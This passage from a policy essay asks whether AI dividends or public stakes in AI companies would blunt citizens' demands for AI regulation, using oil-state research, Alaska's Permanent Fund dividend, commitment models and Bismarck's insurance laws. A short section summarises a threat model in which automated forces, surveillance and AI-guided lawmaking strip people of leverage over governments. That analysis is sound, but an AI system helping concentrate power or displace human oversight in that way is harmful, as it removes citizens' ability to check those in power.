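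### Whose money people think it is

De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) test the other suggestion directly in *Owning It*. They argue that people demand more of leaders when they feel that public money is their own. They call this feeling psychological ownership, and it can differ from legal ownership. An employee may feel that a work computer is hers although the firm owns it, and citizens may legally own a country's oil while assuming that it belongs to the president.

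In the study's laboratory games, one player, as leader, decided how much to put into a group fund, and another, as citizen, could pay to punish a leader who put in too little. Citizens who felt that the fund was theirs punished more. Telling citizens that part of the fund belonged to them also made them more willing to punish. A survey experiment with a representative sample of Ugandan adults gave the same result. With the prompts, people's demands over oil and aid were statistically indistinguishable from their demands over taxes.

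This finding from the taxation experiments explains why simulated taxes had an effect in Paler's study, where participants felt more ownership of the budget after paying, and why telling people the source of the revenue had no effect in Ghana and Uganda. It also means that citizens need not be passive when their government collects little tax from them, provided they think of its revenue as their own.

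Leaders can also weaken people's sense that public money belongs to them. De la Cuesta and colleagues point out that Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's oil "my oil", and that politicians could weaken this sense of ownership by making taxes harder to see. They also suggest, but did not test, that accepting a politician's favours may weaken it, because the recipient comes to see the money as the politician's to give.

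The same dividend could therefore have different effects depending on how people understood it. A fund that began as a donation from OpenAI would be easy to describe as the company's generosity. Sanders's bill would take the shares as a tax, which makes it easier to call them the public's by right, and it would give every citizen the same claim. No one has tested whether Americans would see the two differently, and the existing evidence comes from very different settings. De la Cuesta and colleagues chose Uganda partly because it was a poor and "quasi-authoritarian" country, and most of the experiments on taxation come from places like it. The experiments also used brief prompts and measured people's reactions soon afterwards, while people would have to keep the same understanding of a dividend for decades.

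The experiments suggest that cash alone does not make people noticeably less demanding of government, and that their demands depend more on whether they feel public money is theirs than on where it comes from. But the taxation studies all measured whether people would punish waste or corruption, not their demands about AI. People who see an AI fund as their own might well object when officials waste it, but they might object just as strongly when a regulator delays a model and the fund loses value.

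Evidence from Swedish lotteries suggests that people protect wealth once they have it. Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues found in *Pocketbook Politics* (2024) that winners of large prizes turned against taxes on wealth, property and inheritance. Their other political views tended to move to the right, but not significantly. The low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month tax-free showed no such change, perhaps because they owned nothing that a wealth tax would cover. By that reasoning, a monthly cheque would not change most people's views on regulating AI companies, but a personal account of AI shares would be more likely to.

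## Oil states and the Alaska dividend

The cash and taxation experiments were brief, but some oil states have relied on oil revenue for half a century. They provide evidence of what happens over time when a government hardly needs its citizens' taxes.

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, in a study mostly of Iran. He applied it to any state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in a 1987 book he edited with Giacomo Luciani. In his version, the rent goes straight to the state, and only a few people are involved in earning it, while the majority share it out or spend it. Oil fits this definition because a field needs few workers and a government can take most of the proceeds, whereas most of the money from coffee goes to the many people who grow and sell it.

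### Four ways oil money might weaken democracy

Case studies of oil states often conflated several explanations. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross separated them so he could test them.

- **Taxation.** Oil income replaces taxes, so people demand less of a say, as the theory behind the taxation experiments predicts.
- **Spending.** Rulers use oil money for patronage, which eases the pressure for democracy. Scholars have described this in Saudi Arabia and Libya, and in Mexico, where the oil boom of the 1970s helped to keep one party in power.
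- **Group formation.** The state uses its wealth to keep independent businesses and associations from growing strong enough to demand rights. Scholars disagree about whether governments do this on purpose.
- **Repression.** Oil pays for soldiers and police. During the boom of the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

Compensation for job loss most resembles the spending effect, because in both a government gives money to people who might otherwise oppose it. But patronage works because a ruler can reward supporters and withhold money from critics. A dividend that pays everyone the same sum by formula removes most of that discretion, though a fund whose managers could choose the recipients would restore it.

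The taxation effect would come mainly from workers losing their taxable wages, not from the compensation. Losing the workplaces where people meet might stop them from joining unions or associations, but compensation would not. A government with ample AI revenue could afford more police whether or not it compensated its citizens.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and scored each from 0 to 10 for democracy. States that exported more oil, relative to the size of their economies, had lower scores five years later than other states with similar incomes, religious make-up and earlier scores. The difference was about 1.5 points for a state that relied on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995.

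Poor countries lost the most. On Ross's estimates, a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 would lose 0.93 points within five years of starting to export $10 billion of oil a year. If its average income were $8,000, it would lose only 0.16.

Ross had less success in showing why oil states were less democratic. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods were more democratic, and by his estimate a government whose revenue from these taxes fell from 75% of the total to 25% would lose about one point on his democracy scale. But the effect appeared only within a year of the change, which is odd if taxation slowly teaches people to watch their rulers. Allowing for taxes shrank the effect of oil by 17%, allowing for government spending by 7%, and allowing for military budgets by 6%, so most of it remained unexplained. Ross could test only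 indirectly whether oil money kept independent groups from forming, because he had no good figures on such groups. His measure of taxes also included those on companies, so it does not distinguish a state that taxes millions of workers from one that taxes a few very profitable firms.

Comparing countries with one another also has a basic weakness, which is that they differed before they had oil. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it exported any, so its low score may owe little to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself as its resource income rose and fell, using records back to 1800. They graphed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income grew, democracy seemed to decline in only eight of them and to improve in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Their statistical tests also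 found no general tendency for resource income to weaken democracy. Ross had already reported, in a footnote to his 2001 article, that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he looked only at changes within countries.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using Haber and Menaldo's data. They agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s, but argued that there was little reason to expect one. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the late 1960s a handful of international companies kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West, so rulers could not use that money to buy off citizens. In the 1970s the governments of oil countries seized the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that seizures raised the governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the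 early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

After that, oil producers and other countries diverged:

| Period and type of producer | Yearly chance of becoming a democracy, other countries | Yearly chance, oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980, over $100 of oil per person | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002, over $100 of oil per person | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1981–2002, over $500 of oil per person | 3.51% | 0.74% |

At 3.70% a year, the chance of a change to democracy within twenty years is about 53%. At 1.56% it is about 27%.

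The divergence also undermines Haber and Menaldo's reading of their graphs. Many oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster, which a researcher who looks only at oil states will miss.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Using 1980 as the turning point, Andersen and Ross find that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person goes with a score one point lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, over five years. Using 1984, they find a difference of 4.7 points. Even among oil producers after 1984, oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores. They also say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause, because they lacked reliable data on when each country took control.

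Ross (2013) reviewed the field in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that robust evidence shows petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were on average more democratic than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without.

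Oil therefore seems to help keep dictatorships in power more than it brings down democracies. Andersen and Ross cite several studies that found no average effect on countries that were already democratic, and Ross had noted in 2001 that large discoveries did no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. A likely reason is that citizens of an established democracy already have parties, courts and a free press when the money arrives, whereas people under a dictatorship have to build them against a government that can now afford to stop them.

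These findings are fairly reassuring about whether AI revenue would end free elections in the United States. They are much weaker evidence about AI regulation, because a country can hold fair elections and still loosely regulate the industry that funds its budget. None of these studies measured how strictly governments regulated their oil companies.

### Norway goes on drilling

Norway shows that a country can depend heavily on oil and stay democratic. By Ross's figures, its fuel exports were worth 13.5% of its economy in 1995, compared with 12% for Iran in 1983. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, and it kept taxing its citizens heavily afterwards. It saves its oil money in a public wealth fund that supports the state budget and pays citizens no dividend.

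Norwegian governments have also kept looking for oil. In September 2026, 21 companies applied for licences in the year's exploration round. The energy minister, Terje Aasland of the Labour Party, called new rounds a mainstay of the government's work to develop the industry, according to Tu.no's *21 selskaper har søkt konsesjon på norske oljefelt* (2026). His reason was that Norway should remain a stable supplier of oil and gas. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate warns in *Production outpaces resource growth on the NCS* (2026) that production may fall steeply after 2030 without significant discoveries, so the pressure to keep exploring is likely to grow.

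Part of that pressure comes from unions. In August the main union federation, LO, and the main employers' federation jointly proposed oil exploration in a highly contested northern area (Vadla and Bogen, 2026, *NHO og LO foreslår oljeleting i svært omstridt havområde i nord*). The unions have plenty of influence, and here they used it to support an industry that employs some of their members.

Opponents of drilling still win some limits. In December 2026 a budget compromise widened the area of the Barents Sea where drilling is banned. But the ban did not affect Wisting, which would be Norway's northernmost oil field, according to Euronews' *Norway expands Arctic drilling zone ban as part of budget compromise* (2026). The Norwegian state owns two-thirds of Equinor, the company behind the project.

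Norway is therefore weak evidence that public revenue and public ownership make a government reluctant to shrink an industry. Jobs, exports and voters' wishes also discourage the government from shrinking it, and we can't observe a Norway with oil workers but no oil revenue. The case counts against the stronger claim that a state with a large stake in an industry cannot restrain it at all.

### How Alaska came to pay a dividend

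Alaska is the nearest precedent for an AI dividend. In the late 1960s oil companies found North America's largest oil field on public land in northern Alaska. The state's constitution already required the legislature to manage natural resources "for the maximum benefit of its people". Jay Hammond, the Republican governor from 1974 to 1982, took this to mean that every Alaskan should receive a visible share. He had tried and failed to set up a similar scheme years earlier, as mayor of a fishing district in Bristol Bay.

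Alaska built Hammond's system in three steps. In 1976 a constitutional amendment created the Permanent Fund, which saves and invests part of the state's oil revenue. In 1980 the legislature repealed the state income tax, and Hammond did not veto the repeal. In 1982 the state began paying every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from the fund's investment returns.

Widerquist and Howard (2012), in *Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend*, call the dividend one of the most popular government programmes in the United States and credit it with helping to make Alaska the most economically equal state. The payment reached $3,269 per person in 2008, when the state added a one-off $1,200 from a budget surplus. In the years before the book appeared, payments were more often between $1,000 and $1,500, or $5,000 to $7,500 for a family of five.

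Widerquist and Howard point out that the fund and the dividend are legally separate programmes. Alaska's constitution protects the fund, while an ordinary act of the legislature created the dividend. This difference seemed a technicality for more than thirty years.

### Dividends as a way to make citizens watch

Hammond saw the dividend as a way to share money, but he also believed that Alaskans would watch what politicians did with the oil wealth if they owned a direct stake in it. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, turned this belief into "oil-to-cash", a proposal for poor countries. In *The Governor's Solution*, Moss (2012) reports that the expectation of a regular cheque drew huge public attention to the fund and powerfully constrained Alaska's politicians.

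Under the proposal, a government would pay some or all of its oil revenue to citizens in regular, equal and public instalments, then tax the payments like any other income. For example, if the government paid each citizen $1,000 and took back $300 in tax, the sums would be the same as if it had paid $700 and kept the rest. But the citizen would see the $300 leave, have a reason to ask where it went, and know that everybody else lost the same amount.

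Moss treats the tax as essential, as Hammond eventually did. In a memoir unfinished at his death in 2005, the former governor called his failure to veto the income-tax repeal a mistake. He thought that without the tax, the state could cut "the cord that attaches the public's purse to the fingers of the politicians". In 2004, Arvind Subramanian and Nancy Birdsall of the Center proposed a dividend for Iraq, which did not adopt it. Iraq relied on oil for nearly 90% of its revenue when Moss's book appeared.

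Contrary to Hertz, Moss expects a cheque to make people more vigilant. The experiments in Ghana and Uganda support part of his case, since people there demanded more of leaders when they felt public money was their own. Alaska's experience can show what dividend recipients watch.

### The cheque since 2016

For its first 34 years, the dividend followed a formula in state law, and governors did not interfere. Voters helped protect it. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% rejected using some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget.

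Then the price of oil collapsed, and the state faced a deficit of billions of dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, an independent, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each Alaskan received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula obliged the state to pay the full amount. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. The state constitution bars the legislature from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and the court held that the amendment creating the fund had made no exception for dividends. Each year's dividend therefore needs an appropriation, as spending on schools and roads does, and the governor can veto it.

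Since then the dividend has mostly been smaller than its supporters wanted:

| Year | Larger amount on the table | Amount Alaskans received |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2,050 under the formula | $1,022 |
| 2019 | About $3,000 under the formula | $1,606 |
| 2021 | $2,350, proposed by the governor | About $1,100 |
| 2026 | $1,500, passed by the state House | $1,000, plus $200 of energy relief |

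The veto hurt Walker politically. He gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, won after promising to pay the dividend in full. The Juneau Empire's *Senate panel puts full PFD in budget draft, with caveat* reports that a full dividend in 2019 would have taken $1.9 billion of the $2.9 billion that a new law allowed the state to draw from the fund that year. Dunleavy vetoed hundreds of millions of dollars of other spending, including about $130 million for the University of Alaska. Opponents began a campaign to recall him, and within weeks he agreed to a much smaller cut for the university. Alaskans were willing to fight for services as well as cheques, though those who defended the university were not asking for a tax to fund it.

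The next attempt at a large dividend also failed. In 2021, budget negotiators settled on $1,100, less than half of Dunleavy's proposal (Alaska Public Media, *This year's Alaska Permanent Fund dividends would be $1,100 under budget compromise*, 2021). In 2024, legislators set the dividend at a quarter of the yearly draw from the fund, or roughly $1,360, and energy relief brought the total payment to roughly $1,650 (Alaska Public Media, *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount*, 2024).

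The dispute over the dividend had eased somewhat by 2025. Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD, vote expected as soon as Tuesday* (2025) reports that negotiators did not fight over the amount that year, although falling oil revenue forced them to cut services significantly. Dunleavy then vetoed another $122 million of operating spending, according to *Alaska Budget*, a summary from the National Association of State Budget Officers.

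In April 2026 the Alaska House passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend by 21 votes to 19, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). Every member of the mostly Democratic majority voted for it, and every minority Republican voted against it. The final version paid a $1,000 dividend. It also paid an extra $200 in energy relief, which the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote* attributes to unexpected oil revenue. The same budget gave education another $144 million, according to Mark Sabbatini of the Juneau Independent.

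The dividend competes directly with public services for state money. The 2019 figures imply about 630,000 recipients, so each $100 added to the dividend costs around $63 million. Cutting the House's dividend by $500 saved about $315 million, more than twice the increase for education.

### What Alaskans guarded

Alaskans have protected the fund better than the dividend. The fund was worth $64.5 billion in March 2019, and a law limits yearly withdrawals. Critics say legislators can ignore that law, but it reflects a widespread belief that the principal should last. The dividend has survived, but legislators have paid much less than the formula still in state law provides. Projections in Keithley's *The fiscal amendment* (2026) imply full dividends of about $3.4 billion a year, or more than $5,000 a person, from 2028 to 2036.

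Legislators cut the Alaska dividend by half or more despite its large and popular constituency. Older Americans defeated the Reagan administration's plan to cut Social Security in 1981, but Alaskans who want a bigger cheque have to win a new vote every year, competing for money with teachers, ferry users and the university. The dividend also makes up less of most recipients' income than a pension does of a retiree's, so Alaskans have less reason to make it their main political cause.

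Yet politicians cannot easily abolish the dividend. Former governor Bill Walker, who was running again in 2026, proposed in June to end it with a final payment of $10,000 to each recipient (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). By mid-August, just before the primary, Alaska Public Media reported in the headline of its interview with him that he wanted to "pay a dividend" (Stone, *Former Alaska Gov. Bill Walker wants to boost development, stabilize finances*).

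Alaskans have done little to defend the tax base. The state has had no income tax since 1980, and candidates seldom propose one. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, complains in *The Big Lie* (2026) that most candidates in that year's elections promised a dividend without admitting what paying for it would require. He quotes Representative Jubilee Underwood, a Republican, who wants to fund it "within existing revenues" and restrain spending before turning to taxes.

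Keithley also argues that a smaller dividend works as a hidden tax that falls hardest on the poor. If the state withholds $1,000 from each member of a family of four, the family loses $4,000, which is 10% of a $40,000 income but 1% of a $400,000 income. Oil companies and workers who live outside the state lose nothing, so on this view they avoid paying their share of the cost of government. Keithley is an advocate, but his arithmetic is right. The example also shows that a public fund can relieve an industry of taxes even when citizens receive only part of the money.

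Alaska's record on taxing oil companies is mixed. Widerquist and Howard describe the state's oil taxes as extremely low by international standards. The legislature raised them in 2007, after a bribery scandal involving an oil-services company, and lowered them again in 2013. In 2020 voters rejected, by about 58% to 42%, a measure to raise taxes on the largest fields. In 2026 Tom Begich, a Democrat running for governor, was still calling for a "fair share" of resource wealth (Stone, *Democratic hopeful Tom Begich says Alaska should get a 'fair share'*, 2026).

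The dividend probably does not explain this record by itself. Oil companies employ Alaskans, campaign against tax increases and can invest elsewhere. A tax increase would not threaten the dividend much either, because the Permanent Fund holds shares and other assets around the world and depends far more on global markets than on one company's profits in Alaska. Higher oil taxes might even leave more money for dividends. By contrast, rules that cut AI developers' profits would also cut a dividend paid from their shares.

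Three contributors to Widerquist and Howard's book question the dividend's effect on its recipients as citizens. Steve Winter argues that it makes them complicit with the oil industry. David Casassas and Jurgen De Wispelaere think it does little for the republican ideal of free citizens who are not subject to anyone else's power. Their view fits a payment of $1,000 a year that the legislature can halve.

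Alaska's experience therefore supports only a narrow version of the oil-to-cash argument, that a dividend gives people a reason to watch the fund it comes from. The dividend has not led Alaskans to watch the rest of the budget closely or to ask much more of the oil companies. The lack of a state income tax, which Hammond came to regret, may be part of the reason. If compensation for AI followed the same pattern, citizens would object loudly to the government taking money from an AI fund, but would not look especially closely at whether AI companies tested their models.

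Alaska may soon test whether it can restore the tax link. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, won the governorship in November 2026 and wants to amend the constitutional provision on the fund. He has said he would consider guaranteeing the dividend in the constitution as part of a deal that also rewrote the formula and raised new revenue. Higher oil prices since the start of the Iran war have made such a deal less urgent, because the state has less need to tax its citizens. A barrel averaged $84 in the first two months of the fiscal year, against a forecast of $75, according to Keithley's *This election's fiscal question* (2026).

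## Can a settlement granted from above last once workers lose their leverage?

Alaska's politicians have repeatedly cut a popular dividend, although the people who receive it can vote them out. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may have more to fear, because they also lose the power to strike. If a government or company promises them an income today, they need reason to believe it will still pay in twenty years, when it may no longer need anything from them.

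Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to trust if whoever makes it will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) used this problem to explain the spread of democracy. They later shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for this and related work. In its background paper for the prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) says the same problem keeps in place many institutions that leave most people worse off.

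### Why elites gave away the vote

A small propertied class controlled the British Parliament in the early nineteenth century, yet Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Its members could guess that this would raise their taxes. Lord Elcho, who opposed reform in the 1860s, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". Taxes did rise, from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. The rich could have kept the vote to themselves and handed out money instead.

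Acemoglu and Robinson argue that money would not have been enough. The elite feared a revolution, and Earl Grey, the prime minister, said in 1831 that his reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Rulers can offer an angry crowd money, but they have no reason to keep paying once the crowd has gone home. The crowd knows this, so it holds out for something harder to take back. The vote let poor people set taxes even in years when they could not threaten anyone. In a later book, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) write that political institutions regulate "the future allocation of political power" as well as who benefits from today's policies.

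Their model has a rich minority that sets the tax rate and a poor majority that can revolt only in some years. Each year, the rich see whether the poor can revolt and choose whether to extend the vote, pay transfers or do nothing. The poor then decide whether to revolt. In years when the poor can't revolt, the rich pay nothing.

Let *T* be the transfer in a threatening year, *q* the chance that any year is threatening, and *β* the weight people give to next year compared with this one. The vote is worth *β*(1 − *q*)*T* a year more to the poor than the promise of transfers. If threats are frequent, this gap is small and the rich can prevent a revolt with transfers alone. If threats are rare, the poor would rather revolt than accept a payment that will soon stop, so the rich have to give them the vote. If the two sides can build trust over time, transfers are enough in somewhat more cases,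 but the pattern doesn't change.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that a movement organised well enough to cause trouble every year tends to get money, while people who can do so only occasionally tend to get the vote. They think this may be why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without giving workers more political power, while Britain and France extended the vote. In the model, greater inequality also makes it harder to satisfy the poor with temporary payments, because they could gain more from a revolt.

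### An example with numbers

Suppose a government pays its people 10 in any year when they can credibly threaten unrest, and nothing in other years. If they can do so every second year, they receive 5 a year on average. They could instead use one of the years when they have that leverage to demand a lasting institution, such as an elected body that controls part of the industry's profits. If this is worth 4 a year, whether or not they can threaten unrest, the transfers are the better bargain.

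Automation then weakens strikes and protests until the people can threaten unrest only one year in ten. The transfers now average 1 a year, while the institution is still worth 4. The two are worth the same when people can threaten unrest four years in ten.

The people have to choose in a strong year, because nobody would offer them the institution in a weak one. The table therefore starts with a strong year and shows their expected total over twenty years.

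| When threats fall from one year in two to one in ten | Transfers | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 105 | 80 |
| After 13 years | 77 | 80 |
| After 5 years | 45 | 80 |
| After the first year | 29 | 80 |

People who judged by past experience would take the transfers, expecting 105 instead of 80. They would be right only if their leverage lasted at least fourteen years.

The result also depends on the institution lasting. If the government abolished it after ten years, it would have paid only 40, less than the transfers pay even when threats become rare after five years. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back, because political parties form around new voters and make it hard to exclude them. But France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then excluded 2.8 million of them through new restrictions in 1850. Louis Napoleon seized power the next year.

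### The intelligence curse

In the model, people who lose their leverage may regain it in the next crisis, but some writers on AI expect the loss to be permanent. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes or profits, and because they can affect who holds power, through votes or the threat of revolt. If AI does nearly all the work, the first reason disappears. The "intelligence curse" is the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people, for instance by paying for schools or a welfare state.

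The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse of oil states. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse would be taking hold if AI companies came to supply as much of rich countries' government revenue as oil does in oil states. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

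They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse for two reasons. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, and AI might replace them too.

*Gradual Disempowerment* explains that a government cannot treat its people too badly if its police and army come from the same population, because they might refuse orders or let the government fall. Automated forces would remove that restraint, and better surveillance might let the state stop protests before they began. Elections could continue but matter less if politicians relied on AI systems to decide which laws to pass and how to write them. A government that got little tax or work from most people would also lose less by cutting back their rights.

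In the invented example, this would mean that the chance of a threat in any year fell from one in ten towards zero. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who can rarely threaten the rich win the vote, but people who can never threaten them get neither votes nor money. The last year in which they could make a threat would therefore be their last chance to demand an institution.

Neither work has evidence from a country where AI does most of the labour, because no such country exists. Drago and Laine expect that once AI can replace most labour, governments will compete to attract the owners of capital, so redistribution is unlikely to top the political agenda. If they are right, the proposals from Trump, Sanders and Altman for public stakes in AI companies have a better chance now, while most people still have jobs, than they would later.

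Drago and Laine also discuss rulers who pay out of fear, citing research that found several Gulf monarchies built welfare states in response to threats of revolt. Oman, which had one ruler from the 1970s on, had about the same resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per thousand. Drago and Laine call such bargains unstable because a regime that has bought off its people can always go back to repression. Oman had not done so after nearly forty years, which suggests that payments to people without political power can last a long time. But Oman's ruler still depended on human soldiers, unlike the rulers *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

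### Money instead of lasting powers

According to the earlier argument against compensation, the payment itself weakens democratic checks by removing people's reason to act. If Drago and Laine are right, people lose leverage with or without a payment, and the harm would come from accepting money instead of lasting powers while they could still demand both.

Suppose a union of electricians, who are still essential for building data centres, is campaigning for a regulator that could block dangerous models. The government offers the electricians a guaranteed income if they drop the campaign, and they agree. Fifteen years later, robots build the data centres. The former electricians have a promise from a government that no longer needs them, and there is no regulator. Even if they cared only about the money, they would have done better to accept a smaller payment and the regulator, provided the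 regulator gave them some continuing leverage over the industry.

Some current proposals would pay people only after they have lost much of their leverage. Anthropic would consider digital dividends only if unemployment passed its historical peaks, and Bores's payments would begin once AI had displaced a meaningful number of workers. Waiting makes economic sense because nobody yet knows how many jobs AI will take, but people would then be owed the money when they had the least power to insist on it. A trigger written into law is safer than a company's statement of policy, although Alaska has paid smaller dividends than its legal formula prescribes.

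Sanders's bill comes closer to the lasting institution in the example, because the public would receive shares and votes within 90 days, long before most of the displacement that people fear. But a later Congress could repeal it or sell the shares, and a president could nominate commissioners who seldom used the votes. How long it lasted would depend on how many people were ready to defend it.

People may also have more leverage during mass layoffs than before them. Britain's 1867 reform followed a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park the previous summer. Unemployed people can't strike, but they can march, and they are numerous enough to decide elections. If AI causes sudden mass unemployment, displaced workers might have a lot of influence for a few years before it fades. A slower loss of jobs would be worse for them in this respect, because they might never all be angry at the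 same time.

### Votes do not depend on wages

Retired people cannot strike either, yet older Americans stopped the Reagan administration from cutting their pensions in 1981. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Citizens of a democracy already have the vote that the poor demand in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and they can use it to protect payments or to elect people who will regulate AI. This is a strong reply to the intelligence curse, and Drago and Laine accept part of it. They cite Masi and Ricciuti's finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. This matches the evidence from Norway and other rich oil producers.

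But those democracies still needed most of their citizens to work. American pensioners also depend on a government that taxes their children's wages, so their success in 1981 can't show how voters would fare in a country where hardly anyone's work mattered. Votes may protect payments better than they protect safety rules, because recipients notice when a cheque shrinks, but few people would notice if a regulator tested AI models less thoroughly.

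Drago and Laine note in a footnote that people without jobs might also have more time for politics, which could be an exception to their prediction. The American cash trial gives this little support, because recipients spent most of their extra free time on leisure. But they had not all lost their jobs to the same industry, so they had no common cause.

Elites sometimes share power without facing a serious threat. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they were never likely to start a revolution. Women still won the vote after the First World War, and on equal terms with men in 1928. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this mostly to changing attitudes. They add that votes for women did little to move money from rich to poor, so the elite had less reason to resist.

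By this reasoning, AI companies and their investors would resist a law that took half their shares much more than a law requiring them to test their models. Anthropic already supports mandatory testing, though that may partly reflect the public backlash Amodei describes. The companies' goodwill might therefore be enough to keep testing rules in place after workers had lost their leverage. A large dividend would be harder to keep through goodwill, because its cost would give the companies a reason to oppose it every year.

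### Bismarck's attempt to buy off the socialists

In the 1880s, the German government tried to buy off a workers' movement. Every man over 25 could already vote in national elections, but parliament could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote. The Socialist Workers' Party, formed from two older parties in 1875, won 9.1% of the vote in 1877. After two attempts to assassinate the emperor, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck blamed the socialists without clear evidence. A law of 1878 banned most of the party's activities, and within a year the authorities had closed more than 200 associations and 400 publications. Socialists could still stand for parliament as individuals.

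Bismarck then added social insurance to the repression. He wanted to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed". Health insurance became law in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. The health scheme paid for industrial workers' doctors and medicine, and gave sick workers at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions and employers one-third.

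*Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (Kersting 2025) examines whether this weakened the socialists, using seven elections between 1874 and 1890 in 229 constituencies in Prussia, the largest German state. Industrial workers were both the most likely to be insured and the most likely to vote socialist, so comparing insurance coverage with socialist votes would not be enough to show the law's effect. But about 35% of workers already had health insurance through local or industry schemes, and the share varied greatly, with about 61% covered in textiles but 18% in construction and timber. The new law therefore changed much more in some places than in others, even when they had the same number of industrial workers.

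Kersting used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between places that a policy affected more and less. In an invented example, two constituencies have the same share of industrial workers, and before the law the socialists win 4% of the vote in each. The law gives insurance for the first time to 7% of people in the first constituency and 3% in the second. At the next election, the socialists win 8% in the first and 6% in the second. A national swing to the socialists could explain the 2 points that both gained, but the first constituency's 2 extra points probably came from the law.

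The method is reliable only if the two kinds of place would have changed in the same way without the law. Kersting found no sign that they were diverging before the law, which supports this assumption.

Socialist votes rose more where the law insured more people for the first time. Where the newly insured share of the population was about 2.15 percentage points higher, a typical difference between constituencies, the socialists gained an extra 1.6 points between 1881 and 1884. That is about 80% of their average gain of 2.05 points. The parties in Bismarck's coalition tended to lose votes in the same places, although this is less certain. Turnout did not change significantly, and there was only weak evidence that the socialists won more seats.

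At first, voters were responding to the promise of insurance, because the scheme did not begin until December 1884, after that year's election. Kersting's explanation is that social reform remained the socialists' issue even after the government adopted it. The party stayed credible on it by moving further towards reform and away from revolution. Bismarck told parliament that even modest social reform would not have happened without social democracy and the fear of it, and the party quoted this in its campaigns.

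The insurance law also gave the socialists something legal to organise. Workers could choose a mutual health fund, run by its members, instead of a local or factory fund. The party held more than a thousand events to promote the mutual funds. In 1885 alone, about 800,000 workers joined, nearly a fifth of everyone insured, even though employers contributed nothing to these funds. Kersting found no evidence that migration, wages, job growth or the influence of a banned radical newspaper explained the party's gains.

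Because the study compares places with one another, it can't show whether the insurance made workers everywhere slightly less likely to vote socialist. Still, Bismarck had hoped the benefits would draw workers away from the socialist party, and the workers who gained most from the law did not leave the party. In 1890 the socialists won more votes than any other party, and Bismarck resigned.

The socialists' success depended on already having a party that could claim the credit, with candidates, newspapers and a programme of social reform that predated the insurance law. Workers whom AI displaces from offices, call centres and lorries may share no such organisation. If a company or a president announced a dividend before any movement had demanded one, recipients might credit whoever announced it.

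Kersting's study also partly supports critics of compensation. The party grew, but it became more moderate. Although it opposed the government's colonial policy, 19 of its 24 members of parliament were ready in 1884 and 1885 to back a subsidy for steamship lines that was part of that policy, because it would help unemployed shipyard workers. Some historians count this moderation as Bismarck's real success, since the workers came to accept the German state and the socialists supported it in the First World War. The evidence that insurance made the party more moderate is weaker than the evidence on votes. But if the same happened with AI, a workers' party could win more votes and demand less control over the industry.

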